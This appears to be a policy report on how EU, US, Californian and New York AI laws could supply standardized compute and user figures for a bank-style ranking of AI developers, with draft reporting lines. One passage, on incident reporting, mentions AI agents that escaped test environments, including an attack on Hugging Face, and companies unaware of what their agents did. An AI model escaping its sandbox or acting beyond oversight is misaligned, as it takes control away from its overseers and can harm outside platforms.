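Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company that signs the code must keep its form on file, update it when the model changes, and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Banks, by contrast, send their whole workbook to their supervisor every year. The AI Office must request specific items from the form, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs for its tasks at the time. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

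*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the full code. Of the five American developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimated, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on the list. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the form. Meta has not signed, and neither has DeepSeek. The AI Act's documentation duties still apply to all of them, but companies that have not signed the transparency chapter may show compliance in another way. Whoever compiles the ranking would then have to reconcile documents with different layouts.

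The Commission could make the figures more comparable without a new law. The Act lets it set methods for measuring compute and energy through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but it had not done so for energy by April 2026. Until it does, providers describe their own methods on the form. A delegated act would make the figures for individual models more consistent, but it would not produce annual company totals.

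### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office can compel a provider to answer requests for information, and it first used this power in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The law-firm commentary on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, since Borak had already reported them.

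Under the Commission's requests, more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data had to provide one and explain how they comply with copyright law. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to describe their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes press reports, the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

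The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal dialogues with providers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, and says the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025. The Commission may well have learned similar things from the companies it formally questioned and those it did not. Informal dialogue is a sensible way to supervise companies but a poor way to collect figures for a ranking, because answers from informal talks and formal requests can't be compared unless someone has standardized them.

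The European Commission has had the same difficulty in the narrower area of incident reporting. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to its AI Office. On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about cases in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, such as the attack on the software platform Hugging Face. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters that the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware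 of what their own agents were doing.

So requiring companies to report each event did not give the regulator a reliable total, even though the regulator was the same and there were few companies. For a ranking, companies would have to report the total itself and confirm it when it is zero.

A provider that ignores a binding request, or gives incorrect or misleading information, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is less clear whether the AI Office could use this power to send every provider an annual questionnaire on company size. Mondaq's commentary ties the power to the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which cover documentation and the management of systemic risk. The Commission could argue that it needs user numbers to decide on designations. A company could reply that its total stock of chips has nothing to do with whether it has documented a particular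 model properly. The company's argument seems stronger, at least for company-wide figures.

### Confidential figures and an absent list

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the information it receives confidential. Recital 167 lists trade secrets, intellectual property and national security among the interests at stake. Article 78 still allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

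This provision is the closest equivalent in current AI law to the arrangement under which bank supervisors send raw data to Basel. However, it covers "regulatory authorities of third countries", which may not include an international secretariat. The Commission might have to send figures to a national regulator that has no right to pass them on, or the EU might have to change the provision.

Article 52(6) requires one publication, a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission must ensure that the list is published and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. Because only the models must be listed, the list would not show how much compute each one took or how many people use it. It would still settle which companies a compiler should ask for figures, much as the Basel Committee's sample of banks does.

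The Commission apparently still had not published the Article 52(6) list more than a year after the rules began to apply. Its page on Article 52, which displays the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to guidelines but not to a list. Its answers to frequently asked questions explain notification without mentioning a published list, and its overview of the obligations gives an email address for notifications but no list. In a September 2026 version of its page about the code of practice, the only companies listed are signatories, and any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, whether or not its models carry systemic risk. Some unofficial websites offer their own lists, but these have no legal standing.

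The Commission may have practical reasons for the delay. Providers must notify it about some models before training has finished, so a complete and current list could reveal unannounced products. Listing only released models would avoid most of this problem.

### The American reports that stopped

The United States came closer to regular reporting and then abandoned it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very large models or acquiring very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. By January 2024, the White House said Commerce had begun requiring these reports.

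The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an export-control agency, was given the job. In September 2024, the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed rule to make the reporting permanent, following a pilot survey earlier that year. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes how the rule would have worked.

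A company would have had to report every quarter if it was conducting, or planned within six months to conduct, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. So would anyone with a networked computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100 processors if one counts 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does. SpaceX's Colossus 1 would have exceeded this threshold more than fivefold. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above either threshold.

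After each notice, the Bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would then have had 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting. Most of this resembles bank supervision, in which a small group of firms reports on a fixed calendar and supervisors can query odd answers.

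The content was less like the bank template, because the proposal did not fix a set of quantities that all companies had to measure in the same way. The Bureau could ask about current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The proposal applied to American companies and to anyone located in the United States, so it would have missed foreign developers that work entirely abroad. The Defense Production Act also keeps survey answers confidential by default, which suits a defense survey better than an international ranking.

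President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau had not finalized its proposed rule by then, and apparently never did. The quarterly reports show that a government can design a regular reporting calendar for the largest developers, but they supply no figures for a ranking today.

### California and New York

State laws have filled part of the gap. California and New York kept the federal order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with little revenue could therefore escape those duties even if many people download and depend on its open-weight model.

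California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and a summary of the company's risk assessments. It does not have to include training compute, the number of users or the company's total computing capacity.

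Developers also report privately to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, the use of their own models inside the company. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are the closest thing to regular statistical reporting that American laws now in force require, but they cover risk and need not show how many people inside the company use the models.

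The Office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The statute does not mention foreign regulators. From 2027, the Office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymized and aggregated. This protects the companies but means the report cannot be used to rank them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying the company and its owners. They must also publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The registration could give a compiler an official list of large developers, but not their relative sizes. The EU has yet to publish such a list, even for models.

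### Proposals in Congress and filings in China

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more intrusive than filling in a form with a dozen totals. But the program would examine what individual models can do, and the bill does not require companies to report their size each year, so it would not supply the missing figures.

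China requires companies to file each algorithm or chatbot service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An algorithm filing covers the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The Administration publishes lists of registered services, which could help a compiler find Chinese developers that Epoch AI's estimates leave out. However, the lists do not show how much computing those developers have or how many people use their products.

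### The laws against the five needs

The table compares the main regimes with the needs of a ranking on the bank model. The American proposal never took effect, so the table includes it as a design.

| Regime | Annual figures | Common definitions | Company-level totals | All large developers | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No; notification once per model, other data on request | Partly; common units, but a choice of methods | No; figures are per model | Mostly; any provider on the EU market | Yes, with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
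| 2024 US proposal | Quarterly reports, but without fixed indicators | Partly; common thresholds, open-ended questions | Partly; large clusters and training runs | No; American companies and people in the US | Confidential by default |
| California's SB 53 | No; regular summaries of risk only | For the thresholds only | No | Only above the compute and revenue thresholds | No explicit channel |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; registration and incident reports | For the thresholds only | No | Only above the compute and revenue thresholds | No explicit channel |

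None of the laws in this table now in force provides annual figures on developers' size or company-level totals for computing capacity or users. There are partial common definitions for the training compute of a single model. The EU comes closest on coverage and on sharing information abroad, although it can share only what it has collected. The Commission could tighten the definitions by delegated act, but it could probably obtain the annual totals only if developers had a new legal duty to report them.

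## Reporting computing power

A law requiring developers to report annual totals of "compute" would first have to define the term, which can mean three different quantities. Capacity is the computing hardware a developer controls on a given date. Training work is the number of operations it performs in a year to make its models, and inference work is the number it performs in a year to run them. In the bank template's terms, capacity is a stock, like Level 3 assets, and the other two are flows, like payments.

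A developer's chip capacity limits how much computation it can do. A million Nvidia H100 chips running all year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That total doesn't show how the developer divides its chips between training and inference, so a template needs separate figures for capacity, training and inference.

### What each quantity captures

Computing capacity is the closest match to total exposures, the indicator for a bank's size. It shows how large an operation would stop if the developer failed, and roughly how much business its cloud suppliers would lose. It doesn't show what the chips are used for, so a developer that serves thousands of hospitals could report the same capacity as one that spends the year on experiments.

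Training compute gives some idea of which developers will have the leading models next year, and so whose models other firms are likely to build on. It is a weak guide to who depends on a developer today, and the compute used to train a single model can fall while the company grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's training compute rose about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5.

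Computing used for inference comes closest to measuring how much customers currently depend on a developer, since they lose access as soon as the service stops. It leaves out open-weight models that other people run on their own machines. It also penalizes efficiency, because a developer that halved the computing behind each answer would look half as important with the same customers. This is one reason to count users and tokens served as well.

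Adding training, inference and research compute together would hide these differences. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Inference was less than a third of the total, so a combined figure would mostly have measured research and development. Spending is also a poor substitute for a count of operations. Epoch AI points out that a dollar spent on research can buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging.

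### Two ways to count a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods, which providers can use to find out whether they must notify the Commission of a model. The first starts from the hardware:

> training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves during the run. For example, a hypothetical run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for an H100. At 40% utilization for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), it would use about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

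The second method starts from the model's architecture:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. Training a hypothetical model with 10¹² active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

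If these two figures describe the same run, recomputation could explain why the hardware figure is 28% higher, even if both reporters are honest. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Commission says this recomputation need not count, but a utilization figure measured on the chips may include it. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the six in the formula to eight and the result to 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is more than enough to explain the gap.

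Utilization is uncertain too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. In the invented run, a reporter who assumed 35% instead of 40% would arrive at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The simple architecture formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation. Reporters also need a rule for counting operations. Chips can multiply and add in a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations but some sources count as one, so mixing the two conventions would halve or double a figure.

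Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose either one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for a threshold, since most models are well above or below it, but it is too loose for a ranking by share. If four developers perform 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of work and only the largest makes an error of up to 30%, its calculated share could be anywhere from 32% to 46%.

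A template should therefore prescribe the method. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both the hardware and architecture estimates and a regulator to average them, although their main text calls for the geometric mean and their annex for the harmonic mean. Both means give about 2.7 × 10²⁶ for the invented run. Averaging works for one model but badly for a whole company, which would need parameter and token counts for every experiment of the year. The hardware method needs only chip-hours and utilization, and it reveals less about a model's design. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation on similar grounds. The template should probably use the hardware method for annual totals and ask for the architecture estimate only for the largest run, as a cross-check.

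### Leased chips and joint ventures

Leasing is the hardest problem for the capacity figure because the biggest users and the biggest owners are often different companies. Epoch AI says that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity behind OpenAI (mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave) and Anthropic (mainly Amazon and Google). It also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

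If a chip owner and the company leasing its chips both report them, the ranking counts those chips twice and every company's share of total computing power changes. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company owns 1 million H100-equivalents, uses 400,000 itself and leases 600,000 to a developer. A second developer owns and uses 500,000.

| Company | Share if only the user counts a chip | Share if owner and user both count it |
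|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 27% | 48% |
| Developer that leases | 40% | 29% |
| Developer that owns | 33% | 24% |

Double counting inflates the total from 1.5 million to 2.1 million and reverses the order of the first two companies. The third company loses nine points even though it has no part in the lease.

Consolidation, as used in bank reporting, prevents double counting only within a corporate group. A chip that one subsidiary lends to another counts once, just as a bank's consolidated accounts leave out a loan to its own insurance company. But a cloud company and its customer usually belong to different groups, so both could report the same chip. For them, the template needs a rule based on control, under which a chip counts for the company that decides what runs on it. The cloud company reports the chips it leases to others on a separate line that doesn't count toward its score.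 Reserved chips that the cloud company has not yet switched on don't count for either company.

A developer that leases computing power could game this rule by letting leases lapse just before the reporting date, much as banks shrink their balance sheets at year-end. Reporting the average of the four quarter-end figures as a memorandum item would reveal the drop. The average would also be useful when no one is gaming the rule, because a developer's computing power can grow severalfold within a year.

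When a partner runs a developer's model on chips the partner controls, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, the capacity belongs on the partner's form. But the developer's failure could also harm the partner's customers, so the developer should report this inference work as a memorandum item, using a figure from the partner.

Google and Meta own many chips that their AI labs don't use, such as those that select Meta's advertisements. A ranking of AI developers shouldn't count these chips. The template could take the whole corporate group as the reporting firm, as for banks, but count only chips that develop or run general-purpose models. Where chips switch between uses, the company would allocate them in proportion to the chip-hours spent on each use over the last quarter of the year.

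The bank model suggests that a partner that controls a joint venture should count all of the venture's capacity. If no partner has control, each should count the share it is entitled to use, so that the shares add up to the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer. This makes sense for costing a shared project, but it would merge firms that a ranking has to keep apart.

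### What belongs in a year's training work

Existing guidance covers how to count the computing that went into one model. Several hard cases have different answers in a ranking, which measures how much computing a company performed in a year.

Sources disagree on whether to count failed and experimental runs. The Commission lets providers leave out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which states the position of an industry group of large developers, also excludes discarded versions of a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count all of a project's compute, including discarded branches. Either choice is defensible for a single model, but a company's annual total should include experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development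 compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Without experiments, the indicator would miss most of this compute, and a company could lower its total by labeling runs exploratory. Companies can report final runs on a separate line within the total.

Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then favors those that scored well. Making the attempts takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so a model that generates ten tokens for each one it learns from performs 26 operations per parameter, where the simple formula gives six. The gap is larger for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues'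 figures, its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from the move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

The template should classify operations by purpose. Operations count as training work if the developer generates the output to train, test or improve a model, and as inference if the output goes to a customer or to an employee who uses the model as a tool. An answer to a customer stays under inference even if the developer later trains on the conversation. When a model writes code for the developer's own researchers, the operations also fall under inference, as internal deployment.

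The same rule settles most questions about synthetic data, the training material that models generate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude synthetic data that could also be used to train other models, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities to count. A company total avoids this dispute because it includes all the operations the developer performed during the year, regardless of how the data is used.

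In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's figure, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* includes it. An annual total should leave it out, since the developer already reported that work in the year it trained the teacher. The total should include running the teacher to produce material for the student, because that is new work.

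The rule works less well when a developer buys the outputs of a rival's model through an API. The rival's chips perform the operations and the rival reports them as inference, so the buyer appears to use less computing power than a developer that generates its own data. If the buyer added an estimate, the same operations would be counted twice, and the buyer can't see how much computing power the rival used. Buyers could use the template's comments to state how many tokens they purchased, though the reported figures would remain distorted.

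### Number formats and makes of chip

Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever the precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule by observing that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at higher or lower precision. A template can adopt the rule for training and inference, provided the formula uses the peak speed for the number format actually in use. If the invented run had used 8-bit numbers at 40% of the 8-bit peak, it would have performed about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a reporter who used the 16-bit peak by mistake would have reported half that.

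Capacity needs a stricter rule, because the number of H100s a chip is equivalent to can depend on the number format used to compare them. If a chip is twice as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers but only one and a half times as fast with 16-bit numbers, a fleet of 50,000 would count as 100,000 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 75,000 by the second. Developers use chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the choice of format could favor some developers over others. Peak speed also doesn't reflect memory or the connections between chips, which affect how much useful work a fleet can do.

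Companies should report how many chips of each type they have, and the compiler should convert the counts to a common unit using one public table. The Basel Committee similarly publishes the exchange rates used to convert banks' figures into euros. The table would be imperfect, but its errors would be the same for everyone and open to challenge.

### Draft template lines

The three main lines below would feed the score. The components and memorandum items would help reviewers to interpret them.

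| Line | Definition | Unit | Period | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capacity | Working chips that develop or run general-purpose models | Chips by type, which the compiler converts to H100-equivalents | 31 December | Whole group, including chips leased from others and excluding chips leased to others |
| 2. Training work | All operations to build, test or improve models, including experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | FLOP, by the hardware method | Calendar year | Chips under the group's control, for the time it controlled them |
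| 2a. Final runs | The part of line 2 that went into models released during the year | FLOP | Calendar year | As line 2 |
| 3. Inference work | All operations to run models for customers or employees | FLOP, by the hardware method | Calendar year | As line 2 |
| 3a. Internal deployment | The part of line 3 that served the group's own employees and systems | FLOP | Calendar year | As line 2 |
| M1. Average capacity | Mean of line 1 at the four quarter-ends | As line 1 | Calendar year | As line 1 |
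| M2. Capacity leased out | Working chips that the group owns and others control | As line 1 | 31 December | Whole group, by tenant |
| M3. Partner-run inference | Operations to run the group's models on chips that a partner controls | FLOP, from the partner | Calendar year | Partners under contract |
| M4. Largest run | Estimate for the largest training run by the architecture method | FLOP | Runs that ended in the year | As line 2 |

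A company would report the chip-hours, number format and average utilization for every FLOP entry. As in the bank workbook, it would mark estimates and confirm zeros. The sheet could also check that lines 2 and 3 together don't exceed what the average capacity could have performed at full speed. A company that controlled a million H100s all year and reported 10²⁹ FLOP of 16-bit work, over three times the maximum, would get an error message.

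### Cost and obsolescence

Developers already do much of this counting, though they may object that it is expensive. Computing is one of their largest costs, and they need to know where the money goes. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts that providers will have to track training compute anyway to meet other duties under the Act, such as calculating energy consumption.

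Erben and colleagues note that companies' internal estimates may lack the documentation a regulator would want, and that formal rules would make the accounting more complex. With 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so logs for individual chips would be unmanageable. Averages for each type of chip and each purpose would be enough for a ranking. The main new task would be to sort chip-hours into training, inference and other uses, and a company that has never done so would need time to set up a system. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which seems sensible. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together take up less than 20% of the total, but an omission that large could change the order of two similar companies.

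The definitions could also go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early model that had extra training in reasoning and takes longer to think. The score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77% with little extra computing. If developers can gain that much ability from so few extra operations, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

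This is a serious problem for legal thresholds that use compute to identify dangerous models, but it matters less for a ranking that uses compute to measure the size of a business. A small developer that trained an excellent model with little compute would report a low training figure, and its inference figure would rise as it gained customers.

The definitions would still need regular revision, and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace a metric altogether. Following the bank template, a compiler could collect a new measure as a memorandum item on a best-efforts basis for a year or two, then move it into the score once companies reported it consistently. Replacing the H100 as the unit would be easier, because every share would stay the same as long as the conversion table kept the same ratios between chips.

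## Reporting users and deployment

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, based on a user count that OpenAI had published. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive that status, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The case shows that a developer can count users on a fixed schedule, though the resulting number is hard to use for a ranking.

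### A user count with legal consequences

The DSA requires every online platform and search engine to publish its "average monthly active recipients" in the EU at least once every six months. For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who submits a query and sees the results. Providers average their monthly counts over the last six months and post the figure on their websites. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), they don't have to send the figure to an authority unless asked. Once a service reaches 45 million recipients, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate it as a very large online platform or search engine.

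OpenAI publishes user counts for ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
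| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search was far above the threshold by September 2025, but the designation came eleven months later, apparently because the Commission first had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. The Commission was still assessing this when OpenAI published the 159.1 million figure in April 2026, as Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. It eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing the service's risks and paying for an annual independent audit.

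The European Commission publishes the count next to ChatGPT's name in its list of designated services. In a footnote, it says that providers reported the figures themselves and that publishing them does not mean it accepts their methods. OpenAI warns against relying on the average for any purpose other than DSA compliance.

The warning is reasonable. OpenAI also announces how many people use ChatGPT worldwide each week, and the two numbers can't easily be converted into each other because they cover different regions, periods and parts of the product. Region alone can make a large difference. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) gives Facebook's reported figure of 255 million users in the EU and lists more than 400 million for Europe.

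The gap between search users and all users is harder to estimate. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite a finding that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of its queries. If that chance applied equally to every query, a person who asked one question a month would have a 46% chance of being counted, and a person who asked ten would have a chance above 99%. The search count could therefore be close to the total number of EU users or well below it, depending on how many people use ChatGPT only occasionally. The designation covers ChatGPT, as Search Engine Journal points out, but the number it is based on counts only search users.

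### Court disputes over who counts

ChatGPT's margin was so wide that the counting method hardly mattered. The Commission could have excluded 70% of its 159.1 million users, and the total would still have been above the 45 million threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform designated the same day, reported 46.6 million users, and excluding 3.5% of them would have put it below the threshold. Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) identifies smaller and hybrid services as the ones for which the lack of a clear method could be decisive.

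Under the Commission's 2023 guidance, a provider counts people who look without buying and people who haven't logged in. Where possible, it counts someone who uses both a phone and a laptop as one user, but it is not allowed to track people to find duplicates. It may exclude bots if it is technically able to. These rules leave providers a lot of discretion. LinkedIn, for example, reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in, and the Commission's list shows both figures.

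Zalando, an online fashion shop, took the Commission to court over how to count its platform's users. Only the part of the shop that offers outside sellers' products is an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from the value of those sellers' sales that about 30 million people used this part, while the Commission counted everyone who visited the shop, more than 83 million people. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the judges sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the outside sellers' products. Zalando has appealed.

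In a second case, a single adjustment halved the count. Technius, which runs the adult video site Stripchat, removed duplicate visitors and then cut the remainder by 49% to exclude people who had viewed one page and left, which gave about 31 million. The Commission rejected the cut, arguing that removing duplicates had already excluded those people, and arrived at about 62 million. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the General Court found that the Commission had the power to reject the cut. Technius had meanwhile revised its count to about 37 million for the same period.

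The disputes with Meta and TikTok matter most for a ranking because they concern a supervision fee that designated services pay in proportion to their users. Each firm's count therefore affects what the others pay, much as each bank's figures affect other banks' scores. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission applied one method to all the firms, using estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, instead of the firms' own counts. The court accepted the outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set out its method in a delegated act. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, interprets the rulings as requiring one method for every use of the count. The Commission has appealed, and by November 2026 it had not adopted a method for designations.

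Garot also reports the court's view that overestimates do no harm in a designation, since only the threshold matters. In a ranking by share, however, one firm's overestimate lowers its rivals' shares. A ranking therefore needs a fixed method before the first reports come in, and a legal basis for that method.

### Six measures and four hard cases

No single count captures how widely people use a model. The table shows what a developer's own records would contain in four awkward cases.

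| Case | Monthly users | Business customers | Tokens | Agents running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with three accounts | 3, or 1 if the developer can match them | 0 | The person's actual use | 0 |
| A bank whose chatbot serves 5 million people through an API | 0 | 1 | All of the chatbot's use | 0 |
| An agent that processes a company's invoices day and night | 0 or 1 | 1 | All of the agent's use | 1 |
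| A downloaded open-weight model with a million users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between monthly and weekly users can decide which of two services ranks higher. A service with 100 million people who use it every day and another 100 million who use it once a month has 200 million monthly users, but only about 123 million in a typical week, because a once-a-month user has about a 23% chance of using it that week. A second service with 150 million people who all use it every day has 150 million users by either measure, so it ranks below the first on monthly users but above it on weekly users. Weekly use is probably the better sign of habit, but EU law already requires some services to report monthly users, so a template could score the monthly figure and collect the weekly one beside it.

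Duplicate accounts distort developers' shares of users only when the number of accounts per person differs between developers. If people held 1.2 accounts each at every developer, all counts would be 20% too high, but the shares would be correct. The ratio might differ, for example, because one developer's customers have both a private and a work account. An anonymous survey of the public could estimate each developer's ratio without tracking anyone.

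Deciding what counts as use is harder. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their search results, as Lorente and Gardhouse note. Google Search has 364 million monthly users in the EU. If everyone who sees a summary counted as an AI user, Google's count would be about twice OpenAI's latest one. The Zalando ruling supports this broader count, since it treats exposure as enough to make someone a user. That seems too broad for a measure of importance, because a person who scrolls past a summary would hardly notice if it were gone. The main count should include only people who send a request to a model, with exposure reported on a separate line.

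**Business customers** are easy to count from contracts, but the count is a poor measure of their size, and a company can reduce the count by changing its product. Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, one test for the largest platforms is whether they have 10,000 business users. Elbalad News' *محكمة أوروبية تمنح "ميتا" انتصاراً جزئياً في معركتها ضد قوانين الاتحاد الأوروبي*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes how Meta restricted dealings between businesses and consumers on its Marketplace. The number of active businesses fell below 10,000, and the Commission withdrew Marketplace's designation.

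**People reached through other firms' products** don't appear in the developer's records. In the table's second case, the bank knows its chatbot has 5 million users, but the developer sees only requests from one customer. The developer could ask its largest customers for their user numbers, but adding these together would count some people more than once. If an airline uses the same model to serve 3 million people, 1 million of whom also use the bank's chatbot, the sum is 8 million but the true figure is 7 million. The bank and the airline would have to compare customer lists to find the overlap, which privacy law would probably forbid. The sum is still useful as a rough figure, provided nobody adds it to the number of direct users.

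**Tokens processed** avoid most of these difficulties, because the model handles them wherever the request came from. Developers also bill many customers by the token, so they already keep records. The count needs three rules to be comparable, however:

- Models split text differently. If one developer's software cuts a reference text into 1.2 million tokens and another's cuts it into 1 million, the first will report 20% more for the same work. Each developer could report its count for a public reference text, and the compiler could scale the totals, as with different makes of chip.
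- An agent often sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If ten steps each add 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, which comes to 55,000 tokens for 10,000 tokens of new material. The template should count repeated material once.
- Some models write long hidden notes before they answer. The customer receives the same answer whether the notes run to 200 tokens or 20,000, so the notes belong on a separate line.

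Even with these rules, token counts measure the volume of use rather than its importance. A student who generates a novel for fun uses far more tokens than a hospital that checks for one drug interaction.

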